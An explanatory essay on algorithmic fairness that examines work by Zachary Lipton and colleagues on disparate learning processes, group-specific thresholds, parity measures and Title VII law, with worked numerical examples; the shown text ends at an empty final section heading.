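# Zachary Lipton and the ACMI Lab on the limits of algorithmic fairness

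## The lab, the two papers and the terms they use

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to use machine learning to make decisions about people. Banks use machine learning to choose borrowers, courts use it to help set bail, and employers and universities use it to sort applicants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry, the term covers disputes over whether particular uses of an algorithm are fair in the ordinary sense, rather than naming a special kind of fairness. People disagree about what the ordinary sense requires.

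Computer scientists have mostly tried to make decision systems fair by picking a statistic that they think should match between groups, such as the share of men and the share of women whom a system accepts, and then adjusting the system's model until the two figures match or come close. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, has co-written two papers that cast doubt, from different angles, on whether this can make a system fair.

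In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) take as given the aim of bringing acceptance rates closer together, but criticise a popular group of methods for doing so. (NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2018.) These methods use people's sex or race during training but produce a rule that uses neither when making decisions, and such a rule can reject some of the people it was meant to help. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) criticise the broader approach of correcting unfairness by changing the algorithm, whether through the training data, the learning step or the final cut-off. They argue that fairness metrics, the formulas that measure how far a model's decisions are from some parity between groups, leave out how a disparity arose and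 who ought to correct it.

### Lipton, the lab and the co-authors

Lipton is the Raj Reddy Associate Professor of Machine Learning at Carnegie Mellon and directs the Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence (ACMI) Lab, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Zachary Lipton* profile. The lab works on learning methods, clinical medicine and language, and the ACMI Lab's *Research Topics* page also lists the effect of deployed systems on society as "a primary focus". Elsewhere on its site, the lab says that fairness "requires a philosophically coherent treatment", which is an unusual statement for a machine-learning group and a good description of what the 2020 paper attempts. Lipton was also chief technology officer of Abridge, a company whose software turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes, and the university's profile still lists him in that job. Abridge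 (2026) named San Oo to the post on 21 May, and a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Lipton had moved to a science advisory role there after receiving tenure at Carnegie Mellon. The lab's list of publications stops at 2024, but the ML Anthology's *Lipton, Zachary Chase* page lists seven of his papers from 2025, on subjects such as making language models forget parts of their training data. None of the seven has fairness in its title, so the lab probably spends less time on the subject than it did.

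Alexandra Chouldechova was also at Carnegie Mellon when the 2018 paper came out, and had already proved one of the field's best-known theorems, which shows that certain parities cannot all hold at once. Julian McAuley, of the University of California, San Diego, had been one of Lipton's doctoral advisers. Sina Fazelpour came to the subject from philosophy. The ACMI Lab lists Fazelpour's postdoctoral fellowship in Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department and affiliation with its machine-learning department.

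### From a probability to a decision

Both papers discuss classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, such as "accept" and "reject". A classifier learns from past cases. Each case has features, written x (income, test scores, years of experience), and a label, written y, which is 1 if the case turned out well and 0 if it did not. For a lender, y = 1 might mean the borrower repaid. The learning algorithm uses these cases to build a model that takes a new person's features and estimates the probability that this person's label would be 1.

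The operator turns the probabilities into decisions by picking a threshold t and accepting everyone whose estimated probability is above it.

The choice of t depends on what the operator wants. Lipton and colleagues use a quantity called immediate utility, from earlier work by Sam Corbett-Davies and others. It is E[Y·d − c·d], where E is the average over all applicants, Y is the person's label, d is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and c is a cost between 0 and 1. Each acceptance therefore subtracts c and adds 1 if Y is 1. Accepting someone whose probability of success is p yields p − c on average, so the best policy is to accept exactly the people whose p is greater than c. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan should set c, and therefore t, at 0.8. An operator that only wants to be right as often as possible treats both kinds of mistake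 as equally bad, so it sets c at 0.5 and accepts anyone more likely than not to succeed.

Suppose ten people from each of two groups, a and b, apply for a loan, and the model estimates their chances of repaying as follows.

- Group a: 0.92, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.40, 0.33, 0.21, 0.12
- Group b: 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.42, 0.35, 0.28, 0.22, 0.15, 0.08

The lender applies a threshold of 0.5 to everyone, without looking at anyone's group, and accepts five people from group a and three from group b. If it wants five from each, it can keep the threshold for group a at 0.5 and lower the one for group b to 0.4, which lets in the two applicants at 0.45 and 0.42. It could also raise the threshold for group a to 0.7 and accept three from each. Either way it is using group-specific thresholds, so it has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and knowing that can be a legal problem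 in the United States.

### The legal terms and their technical namesakes

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment decisions that discriminate based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex and religion. (The protected characteristic is z in the 2018 paper and A in the 2020 paper.) Lipton and colleagues explain that interpretation of the statute has produced two notions of discrimination.

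Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. It includes decisions openly based on the protected characteristic and decisions based on a stand-in deliberately chosen for it. Their example of a stand-in is the literacy test for voters, which American officials used to keep Black citizens from the polls without mentioning race.

Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face but have an "unjustified adverse impact on members of a protected class", whether or not anyone intended it. A warehouse that hires only people who can lift fifty kilograms will hire fewer women than men. Whether that effect is unjustified, and so counts as disparate impact, depends largely on whether the job requires the lifting. Unintended differences in outcomes are not always unlawful. Lipton and colleagues warn against inferring discrimination directly from a difference in outcomes, because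 protected characteristics correlate with other traits, and those correlations can produce unequal outcomes that nobody intended.

Programmers cannot code "intentional" or "unjustified" directly, so computer scientists have substituted simpler conditions. Treatment parity holds when a rule does not take the protected characteristic as an input. Impact parity, also called demographic parity, holds when groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. Violations of these conditions are called treatment disparity and impact disparity. An auditor can easily check treatment parity from the list of inputs and impact parity from a count of decisions.

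Technical papers had commonly called these criteria by the legal names, "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact". Lipton and colleagues renamed them because a method can satisfy the technical criterion and still fail the legal and ethical aims behind it. The literacy test rule, for example, had perfect treatment parity because it used only the test result and never the voter's race, but it was still disparate treatment. Conversely, the warehouse shows impact disparity but may have broken no law if the work really is heavy.

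The new names also leave open whether using race or sex as an input is legal. Disparate treatment is illegal by definition, so anyone who applies that term to every such use assumes that the lender's group-specific thresholds are unlawful. Lipton and colleagues point out that the legal status of treatment disparity was debated.

The loan example also shows why a designer might struggle to satisfy both criteria. A single cut-off gives treatment parity but accepts five people from one group and three from the other. Separate cut-offs for each group give impact parity, but they violate treatment parity because the rule has to use group membership. Disparate learning processes, the methods that the 2018 paper criticizes, are meant to satisfy both criteria by using the protected characteristic during training but not in the finished rule.

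### Two measures of disparity

Exact parity is rare, so researchers measure how far a rule falls short of it. Here, q_a is the share of the advantaged group that the rule accepts, and q_b is the share of the disadvantaged group that it accepts. Two measures matter most for the 2018 paper.

The Calders-Verwer gap, named after the computer scientists Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer, is the difference q_a − q_b. The p-% rule requires the ratio q_b / q_a to be at least p/100. In the loan example, the lender with a single cut-off accepts 50% of group a and 30% of group b. The gap is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, so the lender satisfies a 60% rule but fails an 80% rule. To satisfy the 80% rule without changing its decisions for group a, it would have to accept 40% of group b. It could do this by lowering that group's cut-off to 0.43, which would let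 in the applicant at 0.45.

A system can look much more unequal by one measure than by the other. Acceptance rates of 5% and 3% have the same ratio as 50% and 30%, but a gap of only 2 points. Rates of 90% and 70% have the same 20-point gap as the lender's, but a ratio of about 78%. An employer that hires one applicant in fifty will have a small gap almost whatever it does, so the ratio is the more demanding test for that employer.

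Neither measure uses y, so a lender could score perfectly on both by accepting everyone, or by accepting the most creditworthy half of group a and a random half of group b. Other fairness metrics therefore compare the mistakes a system makes in each group. A dispute over an American criminal-justice tool brought these metrics to public attention.

### Parities that cannot hold together

The tool was COMPAS, which many US states and localities use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime when deciding on bail, sentencing and parole. It does not take race as an input. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the other side observed that a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely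 to reoffend. Both observations were correct, because the first was about how often people who would not reoffend were marked as dangerous and the second was about what a judge could infer from a given score.

Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, then proved that, except in special cases, an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both sides' standards when the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group that actually reoffends. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 100 defendants, in which 50 people in Group 1 and 20 in Group 2 will reoffend. It flags 50 people in Group 1, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 in Group 2, of whom 16 reoffend. In both groups, a flag is right 80% of the time and the tool catches 80% of those who reoffend. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in Group 1 who would not reoffend (20%), and only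 4 of the 80 in Group 2 (5%). To raise Group 2's rate to 20%, the tool would have to flag another 12 people who would not reoffend, and then a flag in that group would be right only half the time (16 out of 32).

No cleverer choice of numbers gets round this. Let r be a group's base rate, v the share of flags that are right and s the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags always equals

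r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × s.

The wrongly flagged share is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for Group 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for Group 2. If v and s are the same in both groups, only r can vary, so the wrongly flagged shares differ whenever the base rates do, unless the tool never flags a harmless person or never catches a reoffender. Some readers concluded that fairness itself is impossible, which Fazelpour and Lipton call a misreading.

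A perfect predictor would remove the conflict between error rates, but it would not bring impact parity. It would flag exactly the 50 people in Group 1 and the 20 in Group 2 who go on to reoffend, so the groups' flag rates would differ by 30 percentage points. As long as the base rates stay at 50% and 20%, the tool can flag the two groups at equal rates only by misclassifying some people.

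## The case against learning from group data and then hiding it

An ordinary learning algorithm takes a list of past cases, each a pair (x, y) of features and label, and returns a rule d(x). A disparate learning process, or DLP, takes triples (x, y, z), where z is the protected characteristic, and uses z to push the training towards impact parity. It also returns a rule d(x), which does not take z as an input.

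In *Fairness Constraints* (2015), Zafar, Valera and colleagues explained why designers wanted both treatment parity and impact parity. A rule that ignores sex can still repeat old discrimination through features that correlate with it, but using sex to even out the results "would constitute disparate treatment", in their view, and might lead to reverse discrimination. They proposed a method to avoid both problems, and Lipton and colleagues tested this method as their example of a disparate learning process (DLP).

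The method works with logistic regression, among other models. Logistic regression gives each applicant a score, a weighted sum of the applicant's features, and accepts anyone whose score is above zero. Ordinary training picks the weights that best fit the past labels. Zafar and colleagues also require the covariance between z and the score to stay between −c and c, for some small c that the designer chooses. With two groups, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the groups' average scores, so setting c to zero forces the averages to be equal.

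The covariance is an imperfect stand-in for the p-% rule, which is much harder to build into training. If three men score 1, 1 and −2 and three women score −1, −1 and 2, both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero, but a classifier that accepts positive scores accepts two of the men and only one of the women. Zafar and colleagues found that a lower covariance went with a higher p-% score on their data, but said they had only observed this link and could not derive it.

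### Why group-specific thresholds do better

The argument against DLPs starts from accuracy, the share of decisions that match the labels. In expectation this is E[Yd + (1 − Y)(1 − d)], which multiplies out to

2·E[Yd − 0.5d] + 1 − E[Y].

The first expectation is the immediate utility with c set at 0.5, and nothing else in the line depends on the rule. The most accurate rule is therefore the one with the highest immediate utility at that cost. (Lipton and colleagues print the constant as 1 + E[Y]. The slip is harmless, since the constant is the same for every rule.)

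This allowed them to use a result about bail. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) had proved that a court required to detain equal shares of each racial group maximizes utility by setting a risk threshold for each group and detaining everyone above it. Using data from Broward County, Florida, they estimated that even with these thresholds, equal detention rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%, compared with a single threshold that detained the same number of people.

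Lipton and colleagues extend the result to two limits looser than exact parity, a cap on the Calders-Verwer gap and a p-% rule. Suppose the best rule within the limit accepts a share q_a of group a and q_b of group b. Accepting a person whose probability of success is p adds p − 0.5 to the utility, so the best rule accepts the people with the highest p in each group, which means applying one threshold per group.

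In Theorem 4, they compare this rule with a DLP that matches its acceptance rate in each group. Wherever the two disagree, the DLP has accepted someone below their group's threshold in place of someone from the same group above it, which lowers expected accuracy. A DLP is therefore never more accurate than group-specific thresholds at the same acceptance rates, and it is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

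Take eight applicants with these probabilities of success:

- Group a: 0.9, 0.8, 0.65, 0.55
- Group b: 0.7, 0.45, 0.4, 0.2

A single threshold of 0.5 accepts all four applicants from group a and one from group b, with an expected accuracy of about 69%. Equalizing the acceptance rates requires changing three decisions. Rejecting the applicant at 0.55 lowers the chance of a correct decision from 0.55 to 0.45, a loss of 0.1. Accepting the applicant at 0.45 also loses 0.1, and accepting the one at 0.4 loses 0.2. Any other change that narrows the gap loses at least 0.3. The most accurate way to equalize the rates is therefore to accept the top three in each group, with thresholds of, say, 0.6 for group a and 0.3 for group b. This lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4 out of eight, or 5 percentage points of accuracy.

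Now suppose that the four people in group b are women, and that the one at 0.7 has short hair while the other three have long hair. A rule that uses hair length but not sex might accept the same three people from group a and the three long-haired women. Its acceptance rates are again equal. But rejecting the woman at 0.7 loses 0.4 correct decisions and accepting the one at 0.2 loses another 0.6, bringing the total loss to 1.4, or 17.5 percentage points. The rule is now right about 52% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. These numbers were chosen to make the loss large. The theorem gives only the direction of the loss, which could be tiny in practice.

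The best rule in the theorem uses group membership both to set a threshold for each group and to estimate probabilities. If women with a given test score repay more often than men with the same score, a model that takes sex as an input can account for the difference, unlike a DLP's finished rule. Some of a DLP's shortfall may therefore come from cruder probability estimates, regardless of its thresholds.

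The proof also assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities, which nobody does, and it covers only a few measures of disparity. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove that group-specific thresholds remain optimal for a wide range of fairness scores, including ones that count how much a decision helps or harms the person. But for some of these scores the best threshold is a ceiling, so the rule accepts the people in a group who are least likely to succeed. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) had already found something similar for sufficiency, a standard under which a decision must be equally informative about people from every group. The best rule under that standard treats people unfairly within every group but one. Group-specific thresholds therefore select each group's most promising members under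 the gap and the p-% rule, but not under every fairness measure.

### Hair length and graduate admissions

Theorem 4 leaves open which people a DLP would wrongly reject. Lipton and colleagues looked for them in two experiments, published in 2018.

Lipton and colleagues first simulated 2,000 hiring cases in which the employer had hired on work experience alone. Men had more experience on average, so the employer had hired more of them. Women had longer hair on average, but hair length had not affected hiring. When they trained the DLP of Zafar and colleagues on these records, it brought women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by scoring long-haired applicants higher. It rejected several short-haired women with twelve or more years of experience whom the employer would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired under the old practice.

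Lipton and colleagues call this within-class discrimination, meaning unequal treatment of members of the same group because of features irrelevant to the decision. They grant that no one would knowingly give a hiring program data on hair length. But a DLP can raise women's scores only by rewarding features that are more common among women, and it will do so whether or not they are relevant to the job.

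The second experiment used real applications from about 9,000 students to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university over eleven years. Faculty reviewers had marked each applicant as above or below the bar. Men and women had done almost equally well, so Lipton and colleagues simulated discrimination by changing 25% of the admitted women's labels to rejections. They trained models on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

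The other features said little about an applicant's sex. A model that tried to predict it reached an AUC of 0.59, which means that, given a random woman and a random man, it would pick out the woman 59% of the time. Even so, the DLP's changes followed the prediction. Applicants who looked male on paper, because of their country or their interests, tended to lose places, and those who looked female tended to gain them. The DLP rejected 43 people whom the unconstrained model would have admitted, and 5 of them were women. (Fazelpour and Lipton return to the admissions case in 2020 to make a different point, about incentives.)

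For comparison, Lipton and colleagues started from the unconstrained model's decisions and changed them one at a time, each time choosing the change that closed the most of the gap per unit of accuracy lost, as in the example of the eight applicants. This is equivalent to setting the best group-specific thresholds. The unconstrained model had a p-% score of 71.4, meaning women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The DLP raised the score to 77.6, and group-specific thresholds raised it to 78.3 with the same accuracy as the DLP.

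The 0.7-point advantage is small, and so is the number of women adversely affected, five among roughly 4,500 test cases. The methods differed more in the highest score they could reach. The DLP could not exceed 77.6 at any setting, while thresholds reached about 100 with a further loss of less than 1% in accuracy.

### Order and harm within a group

Besides their claim about accuracy, Lipton and colleagues draw two moral claims from these experiments. Group-specific thresholds keep a rational ordering, meaning nobody loses a place to a lower-rated member of the same group. They also do no harm to the disadvantaged group, because they never reject a member whom the unconstrained rule would have accepted. The DLP violated both principles in both experiments.

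Keeping people's order within a group is good only if that order was right. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) examined several popular methods for reducing bias and found that some reshuffle people within groups, often in ways that are hard to explain. They also proved that reshuffling could make sense when past bias fell harder on some members of a group than on others, because the order itself is then wrong and separate thresholds would preserve the mistake. If the bias lowered everyone's score in the group but left their order intact, separate thresholds on the existing scores can recover the fair decisions, and there is no practical reason to use anything else.

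The admissions study simulated discrimination that affected all women equally. Deleting a random quarter of women's admissions multiplies every woman's chance by 0.75 and leaves the ranking among women unchanged. A model that sees sex would learn to rate a woman with a true chance of 0.5 at 0.375, and a cut-off of 0.375 for women would undo the damage exactly. Real discrimination may be less uniform. Suppose an employer used to turn away women with career gaps but treated other women fairly. Separate thresholds for men and women would leave the women with gaps at the bottom of the women's list. A DLP might well raise them, because career gaps are more common among women, so the mechanism that rewarded long hair would do some good here. The objection to within-class discrimination is strongest when the feature is irrelevant, as hair length was by design.

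The claim about harm covers only the disadvantaged group. In the example of the eight applicants, the thresholds took a place from the person at 0.55 in group a, and 38 of the 43 people whom the DLP newly rejected in the admissions study were men. Not every DLP has to harm the group it is meant to help, either. Zafar and colleagues had included a version that lets the designer pick people in the training data whom the unconstrained rule accepts and stop the new rule from rejecting them. In their tests on real data, this version accepted more people from both groups but was less accurate for the same p-% score. The harm to women that Lipton and colleagues found is therefore evidence against only the basic version.

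### The public datasets

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets, this time without adding any discrimination. Three of them show the range of results. The protected characteristic is sex in Income and Credit, and marital status in Customer. The last column gives the p-% score that thresholds reached at the DLP's accuracy.

| Dataset | Outcome predicted | Unconstrained: p-% score (accuracy) | DLP: p-% score (accuracy) | Thresholds: p-% score |
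|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Earns over $50,000 | 31 (0.85) | 29 (0.85) | 52.9 |
| Customer | Customer leaves | 49 (0.80) | 84 (0.79) | 100.2 |
| Credit | Card holder defaults | 88 (0.82) | 85 (0.74) | 100.0 |

On Customer, the DLP reduced the disparity, but thresholds worked better. On Income, the DLP made the disparity slightly worse, while thresholds improved the score by more than 20 points at the same accuracy. Credit is an anomaly, because the DLP lost eight points of accuracy and ended up further from parity than the model it was supposed to correct. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the method's approximate way of pursuing its goal, which comes with no guarantee of accuracy. The thresholds' perfect score on Credit is also less impressive because they were allowed to lose the same eight points of accuracy.

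Results like these combine what a rule loses by not seeing the group with what it loses through poor training. Wilms and Heitz had the same problem with a newer blind method on the Income data. It did worse than thresholds even when both methods were only maximizing accuracy. The best rule in that case has the same cut-off for everyone, so seeing the group could not have helped. The 2018 figures are good evidence that practitioners would have done better with thresholds than with this particular DLP, but they do not measure the loss from blindness itself. Also, two of the three outcomes in the table are a customer leaving and a card holder defaulting, and it is not obvious that anyone should want to predict those at equal rates across groups.

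### What the reviewers thought

NeurIPS published three anonymous reviews of the paper by Lipton and colleagues, and they disagreed about how much it had achieved.

The first reviewer complained that the paper never answers the question in its title, *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* It shows that DLPs have faults, but another method might reduce impact disparity without treatment disparity. In a note added after the authors' rebuttal, the third reviewer asked them to answer the question more directly or change the title. They kept the title. The literal answer is no, since the DLP in the hair-length simulation made hiring decisions without using anyone's sex and still brought women's hiring rate up to men's. The paper supports a narrower claim, that getting the *best* trade-off between accuracy and impact parity generally requires treatment disparity.

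The second reviewer found the results "underwhelming" because the theory follows almost directly from the work of Corbett-Davies and colleagues and the experiments confirm what the theory already implies. The criticism of the theory is fair. The final text itself presents the result for exact parity as a direct corollary of the earlier work and credits Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson with independently deriving the same kind of rules. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had also remarked that threshold rules stay optimal when parity need hold only approximately. The paper is new in using these results against a whole class of methods and in giving evidence about who loses under them.

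The third reviewer thought this was enough, writing that the paper's negative results would be "significant in the long-term" because so much recent work had relied on DLPs without considering their shortcomings. But the reviewer wanted the paper to state plainly that the theory assumes access to the optimal classifier, whereas real classifiers learn from limited data. The final text does state this, and adds that unbalanced or unrepresentative data can make the gains hard to realize, but it does not explain when a practitioner should expect them. The reviewer also asked for experiments with separate models for separate groups, and the published tables do not include any.

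Later evidence on this point favors thresholds. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them from the US census. They took the most accurate model, ignoring fairness, and set a separate threshold on its scores for each group. The result matched or beat every other method they tried, at every level of disparity. However, they measured disparity in error rates, whereas Lipton and colleagues had measured it in acceptance rates. Other researchers have also built artificial cases in which thresholds are not the best choice. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such cases did not appear in their data because modern models of tabular data already come close to the true probabilities. If they are right, the assumption that worried the third reviewer matters little for data of that kind.

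The second reviewer also raised an objection that no experiment could settle. If courts would allow a DLP in some setting where they would forbid group-specific thresholds, a DLP might be the best rule an employer could lawfully use, and its lower accuracy would not be a reason to reject it. Lipton and colleagues argue that a DLP would fare no better in court than group-specific thresholds, since it can treat people according to their sex without taking sex as an input.

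## Whether a rule that cannot see group membership still uses it

Lipton and colleagues base their legal doubt about DLPs on a case in which an applicant's features x completely determine sex z, so that z = g(x) for some function g. A designer can then rewrite any rule f(x, z) as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without taking sex as an input. The new rule has treatment parity, but they consider it "no less legally suspect" than the old one.

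Lipton and his coauthors admit that features rarely reveal group membership completely. A job application, for example, usually reveals an applicant's sex only in part, and for such cases their 2018 paper offers experiments but no proof.

### The best blind rule

Suppose a designer wants the most accurate rule d(x) that keeps the acceptance gap, q_a − q_b, at or below some limit γ. Let p(x) be the probability of success given the features alone. The accuracy of a rule that sees only x is then a constant plus

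E[(2p(X) − 1)·d(X)].

The gap can take the same form. By Bayes' rule, the share of group a that the rule accepts is E[d(X)·P(a|X)/P(a)], and likewise for group b. The gap is therefore E[d(X)·s(X)], where

s(x) = P(a|x)/P(a) − P(b|x)/P(b).

So accepting people with features x contributes 2p(x) − 1 to accuracy and s(x) to the gap. The designer sets a price λ on the gap and accepts whenever the first is worth at least the price of the second:

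2p(x) − 1 ≥ λ[P(a|x)/P(a) − P(b|x)/P(b)].

If λ makes the gap exactly γ, no other blind rule within the limit can be more accurate. A more accurate rule would need either a gap larger than γ or a larger total of 2p(x) − 1 − λs(x), and this rule already accepts everyone who adds to that total and nobody who subtracts from it. Menon and Williamson derived a rule of this form in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), a year before the NeurIPS paper appeared.

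The left side is the gain in accuracy from accepting someone instead of rejecting them, as in the example of the eight applicants. On the right, P(a|x)/P(a) measures how much more common these features are in group a than among all applicants. If 60% of applicants are men, and 90% of applicants with a certain work history are men, the ratio is 1.5 for men and 0.25 for women. The bracket is then 1.25, so accepting people with that work history widens the gap. If the features are unrelated to group membership, both ratios are 1 and the bracket is zero. The multiplier λ is zero when a single cut-off already satisfies the limit, and it rises as the limit tightens.

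Suppose that half the applicants are men and that λ is 0.2. The formula simplifies to a cut-off of 0.5 + 0.2 × (2P(a|x) − 1), where P(a|x) is the probability that an applicant with features x is a man. Two women each have a 0.55 chance of success, so a single cut-off of 0.5 would accept both. 75% of applicants with the first woman's features are men, so her cut-off is 0.6 and the rule rejects her. Only 25% of applicants with the second woman's features are men, so her cut-off is 0.4 and the rule accepts her. It also accepts a third woman with the same 0.4 cut-off, whose chance of success is only 0.45. The correction is meant to help women, but it rejects the first woman because her features are more common among men.

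If the features reveal everyone's sex, P(a|x) is always 1 or 0. The cut-offs become 0.7 for every man and 0.3 for every woman, which are group-specific thresholds. Better proxies for sex therefore bring a blind rule closer to the accuracy of a rule that uses sex directly. This explains a warning in the 2018 paper that DLPs reward practitioners for adding features that predict group membership, even if those features don't help predict the outcome.

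For the p-% rule, which requires q_b to be at least r times q_a, the designer only has to multiply the first ratio in the bracket by r. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) extends the result for the gap to decisions with more than two outcomes. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) covers limits on ratios and several protected characteristics at once. In both papers, the best blind rule still depends on the probabilities of group membership.

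### Proofs that blindness disturbs the order

In the hair-length experiment, a DLP hired long-haired applicants to help women. The experiment used only one method, which had known weaknesses, but two later papers make it hard for defenders of DLPs to blame the result on that method.

Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, proved that the most accurate blind classifier under exact impact parity has a threshold that varies with the probabilities of group membership. They present this as the theoretical explanation for what Lipton and colleagues had observed. They also show that guessing each applicant's group and applying that group's threshold does not generally produce parity, because some people get the wrong threshold.

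Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, extended the analysis to predicting a quantity, such as a salary, for two groups. The best blind prediction depends only on the outcome a person's features predict and how strongly those features indicate one group or the other. They also proved that every blind prediction satisfying parity must reorder people within a group, provided that the features never determine anyone's group with certainty and that the unconstrained prediction violates parity.

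For accept-or-reject decisions, they prove that the best blind rule under a parity constraint differs from the unconstrained rule in one of three ways. It only adds acceptances, it only removes them, or it rejects someone the unconstrained rule would have accepted while accepting a lower-rated member of the same group. The three women above are an example of the third case. Within-class discrimination is therefore a normal result of combining parity with blindness, though the proofs do not establish how many people it affects.

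### Looking inside neural networks

These theorems describe ideal rules. A real DLP has limited data and an approximate training method, so it might reduce the gap in some other way. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested this in neural networks.

They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling", "young" and "male". From nine attributes they formed 72 pairs, with one attribute to predict and one to treat as protected. For each pair they trained networks with a penalty on the gap between groups, set at twelve different strengths. They then froze each network and tested how well a simple linear classifier could recover the protected attribute from its last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the classifier tended to become more accurate as the penalty grew, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant.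 When the networks predicted "attractive" with sex as the protected attribute, the classifier's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

Lohaus and colleagues also built a comparison model that uses sex openly, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its decisions. The model takes a weighted sum of two outputs, one for the task and one that predicts sex. It matched the penalized network's decisions about as closely as a second penalized network did when trained from a different random start. They then replaced each person's predicted sex in the comparison model with a typical value for the other sex. This changed up to 30% of decisions for the fairest networks, while retraining with a new random start changed only about 7%.

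This is good evidence that the penalized networks behaved as if they had separate cut-offs for men and women. However, the 30% comes from the imitation, not the network itself, and because retraining also changes decisions, nobody can say that sex decided any particular person's case. In one task the penalty had only reduced the gap from 15 points to 10, and few decisions depended on predicted sex. Photographs are also an extreme case, since they show a person's sex almost perfectly. The graduate applications in the 2018 study barely revealed it, so a network trained on those would have much less information about sex to use.

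### Is it disparate treatment?

Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race or sex. An employer that wants to narrow a gap between groups therefore has a strong reason to prefer a disparate learning process (DLP) to group-specific thresholds, if courts will accept that the two are legally different.

Much of the argument depends on *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did considerably better than Black candidates. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city discarded the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate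 impact. But the Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

A DLP can look like the kind of design the Court allowed, because its designer uses group data in advance and no applicant loses a result already earned. Lipton and colleagues themselves call DLPs "well aligned" with the ruling in this sense. Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach, in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (2019), defend DLPs as lawful under Title VII. Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), likewise considered it safer to build nondiscrimination into an algorithm from the start than to adjust its scores afterwards.

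Lohaus and colleagues reply that this defense relies on not knowing how the finished system works. American courts can infer intent from systematically worse treatment of people who are "similarly situated" apart from a protected characteristic. They think it doesn't matter whether a system receives a person's sex as data or infers it from a photograph. If a network makes the same decisions as a model that openly adjusts scores by sex, they argue, the law should treat the two alike. They conclude that such networks are likely to be unlawful in many settings, although they reject a single verdict on all fair algorithms. They cite *Hunt v. Cromartie*, a 1999 case about voting districts, as an example of location standing in for race, but this precedent is weaker than they suggest because the Supreme Court sent the question of motive back for trial and later ruled for the state.

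They also identify an employer's best defense for adjusting scores. Two people with the same score are similarly situated only if the score measures merit. If past managers marked women down, a woman and a man with equal scores may not be equally good, and adjusting the scores could correct an error. The employer would need evidence that the labels are biased, and a disparity in outcomes is not enough on its own.

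Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2019), argues more broadly that combining racial data with any fairness constraint expresses an intent to treat races differently, even if the data are used only during training. He also suggests comparing the decisions made with and without the constraint, and counting anyone whose result changes as having been treated differently. Yet he thinks affirmative-action law leaves room for some of these methods. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), look for a legal basis in government-contracting law, which has allowed racial remedies tied to an institution's own past discrimination. Both articles predate the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which makes affirmative-action law a less secure defense for these methods.

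Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that designers make many choices in building a model, so there is no single correct model for a fairness measure to distort. On this view, an applicant has no claim to the result an earlier version would have given. Kim concludes that not every use of race in design is discrimination that needs an affirmative-action defense. Correcting unrepresentative data, for instance, may simply remove a bias.

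The neural-network experiments help show when this reply is convincing. If a correction changes no more decisions than retraining would, an applicant can hardly say that the original model was the proper baseline. The reply is much less convincing when 30% of decisions depend on predicted sex and only 7% on the random start. None of the court cases discussed here involved a machine-learning model, so we can only guess how a judge would weigh such figures.

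### The law at the end of 2026

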